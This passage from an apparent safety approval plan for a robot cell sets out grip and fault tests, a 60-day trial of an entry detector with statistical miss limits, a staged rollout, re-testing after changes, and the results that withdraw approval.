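| 300 abrupt stops with each type of gear, some of them badly gripped | No dropped gear, and the grip sensor detects every bad grip |
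| Deliberate faults: a blind detector, a frozen image, a late report with a new time stamp | The scanner's stop works every time, and the monitor slows the arm after every late report |
| 60 production days with the detector running alongside the scanner | At most 11 misses in 19,200 entries |
| Staged entries: crouching, carrying a housing, new work clothes | The integrator explains every miss and restricts use where necessary |

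The 300 stops would show only that fewer than one stop in 100 causes a dropped gear, so the cell also needs the grip sensor. The limit of 11 misses follows from G3. A detector that missed exactly one entry in 1,000 would miss about 19 in the trial, with only a 3% chance of missing 11 or fewer.

For the next 20 production days, the detector would slow the arm on one shift, with a supervisor present. If the results stayed within their limits, the firm would extend this to all shifts. The integrator would then check the records every 20 production days and repeat the whole review within 300 days, or sooner if 92% prior confidence in the scanner's stop seems too high.

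The integrator repeats the tests that a change invalidates and reopens every defeater that the change could affect. After retraining a detector, for example, the integrator repeats the 60-day trial. A change to the arm, the scanner or the gears also resets the count of failure-free days for the conventional protection.

Everyone should know before production starts which results withdraw approval:

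| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The arm is still moving when a worker could reach it, or contact exceeds the force limits | Stop the cell; approval ends until engineers have found and removed the cause |
| A stop takes more than 0.30 s or 0.15 m | Stop the cell until the integrator has corrected the braking or enlarged the field |
| The arm drops a gear during a stop | Stop the cell and repeat the grip tests |
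| Someone has changed the scanner's field or installed an unapproved detector | Stop the cell and restore the approved version |
| The detector misses 12 or more entries in 20 production days | Withdraw the detector's approval and limit the arm to 0.25 m/s |
| Needless stops double or halve within 20 production days | Keep the approval, but inspect the cell the same day |

A detector that just meets its limit would miss about six entries in 20 production days. By chance, it would reach 12 misses in about one in 33 such periods, so the firm will occasionally withdraw a detector that is still good enough, but it loses only some production by doing so. The person who decides on these results should not also be responsible for the cell's output.
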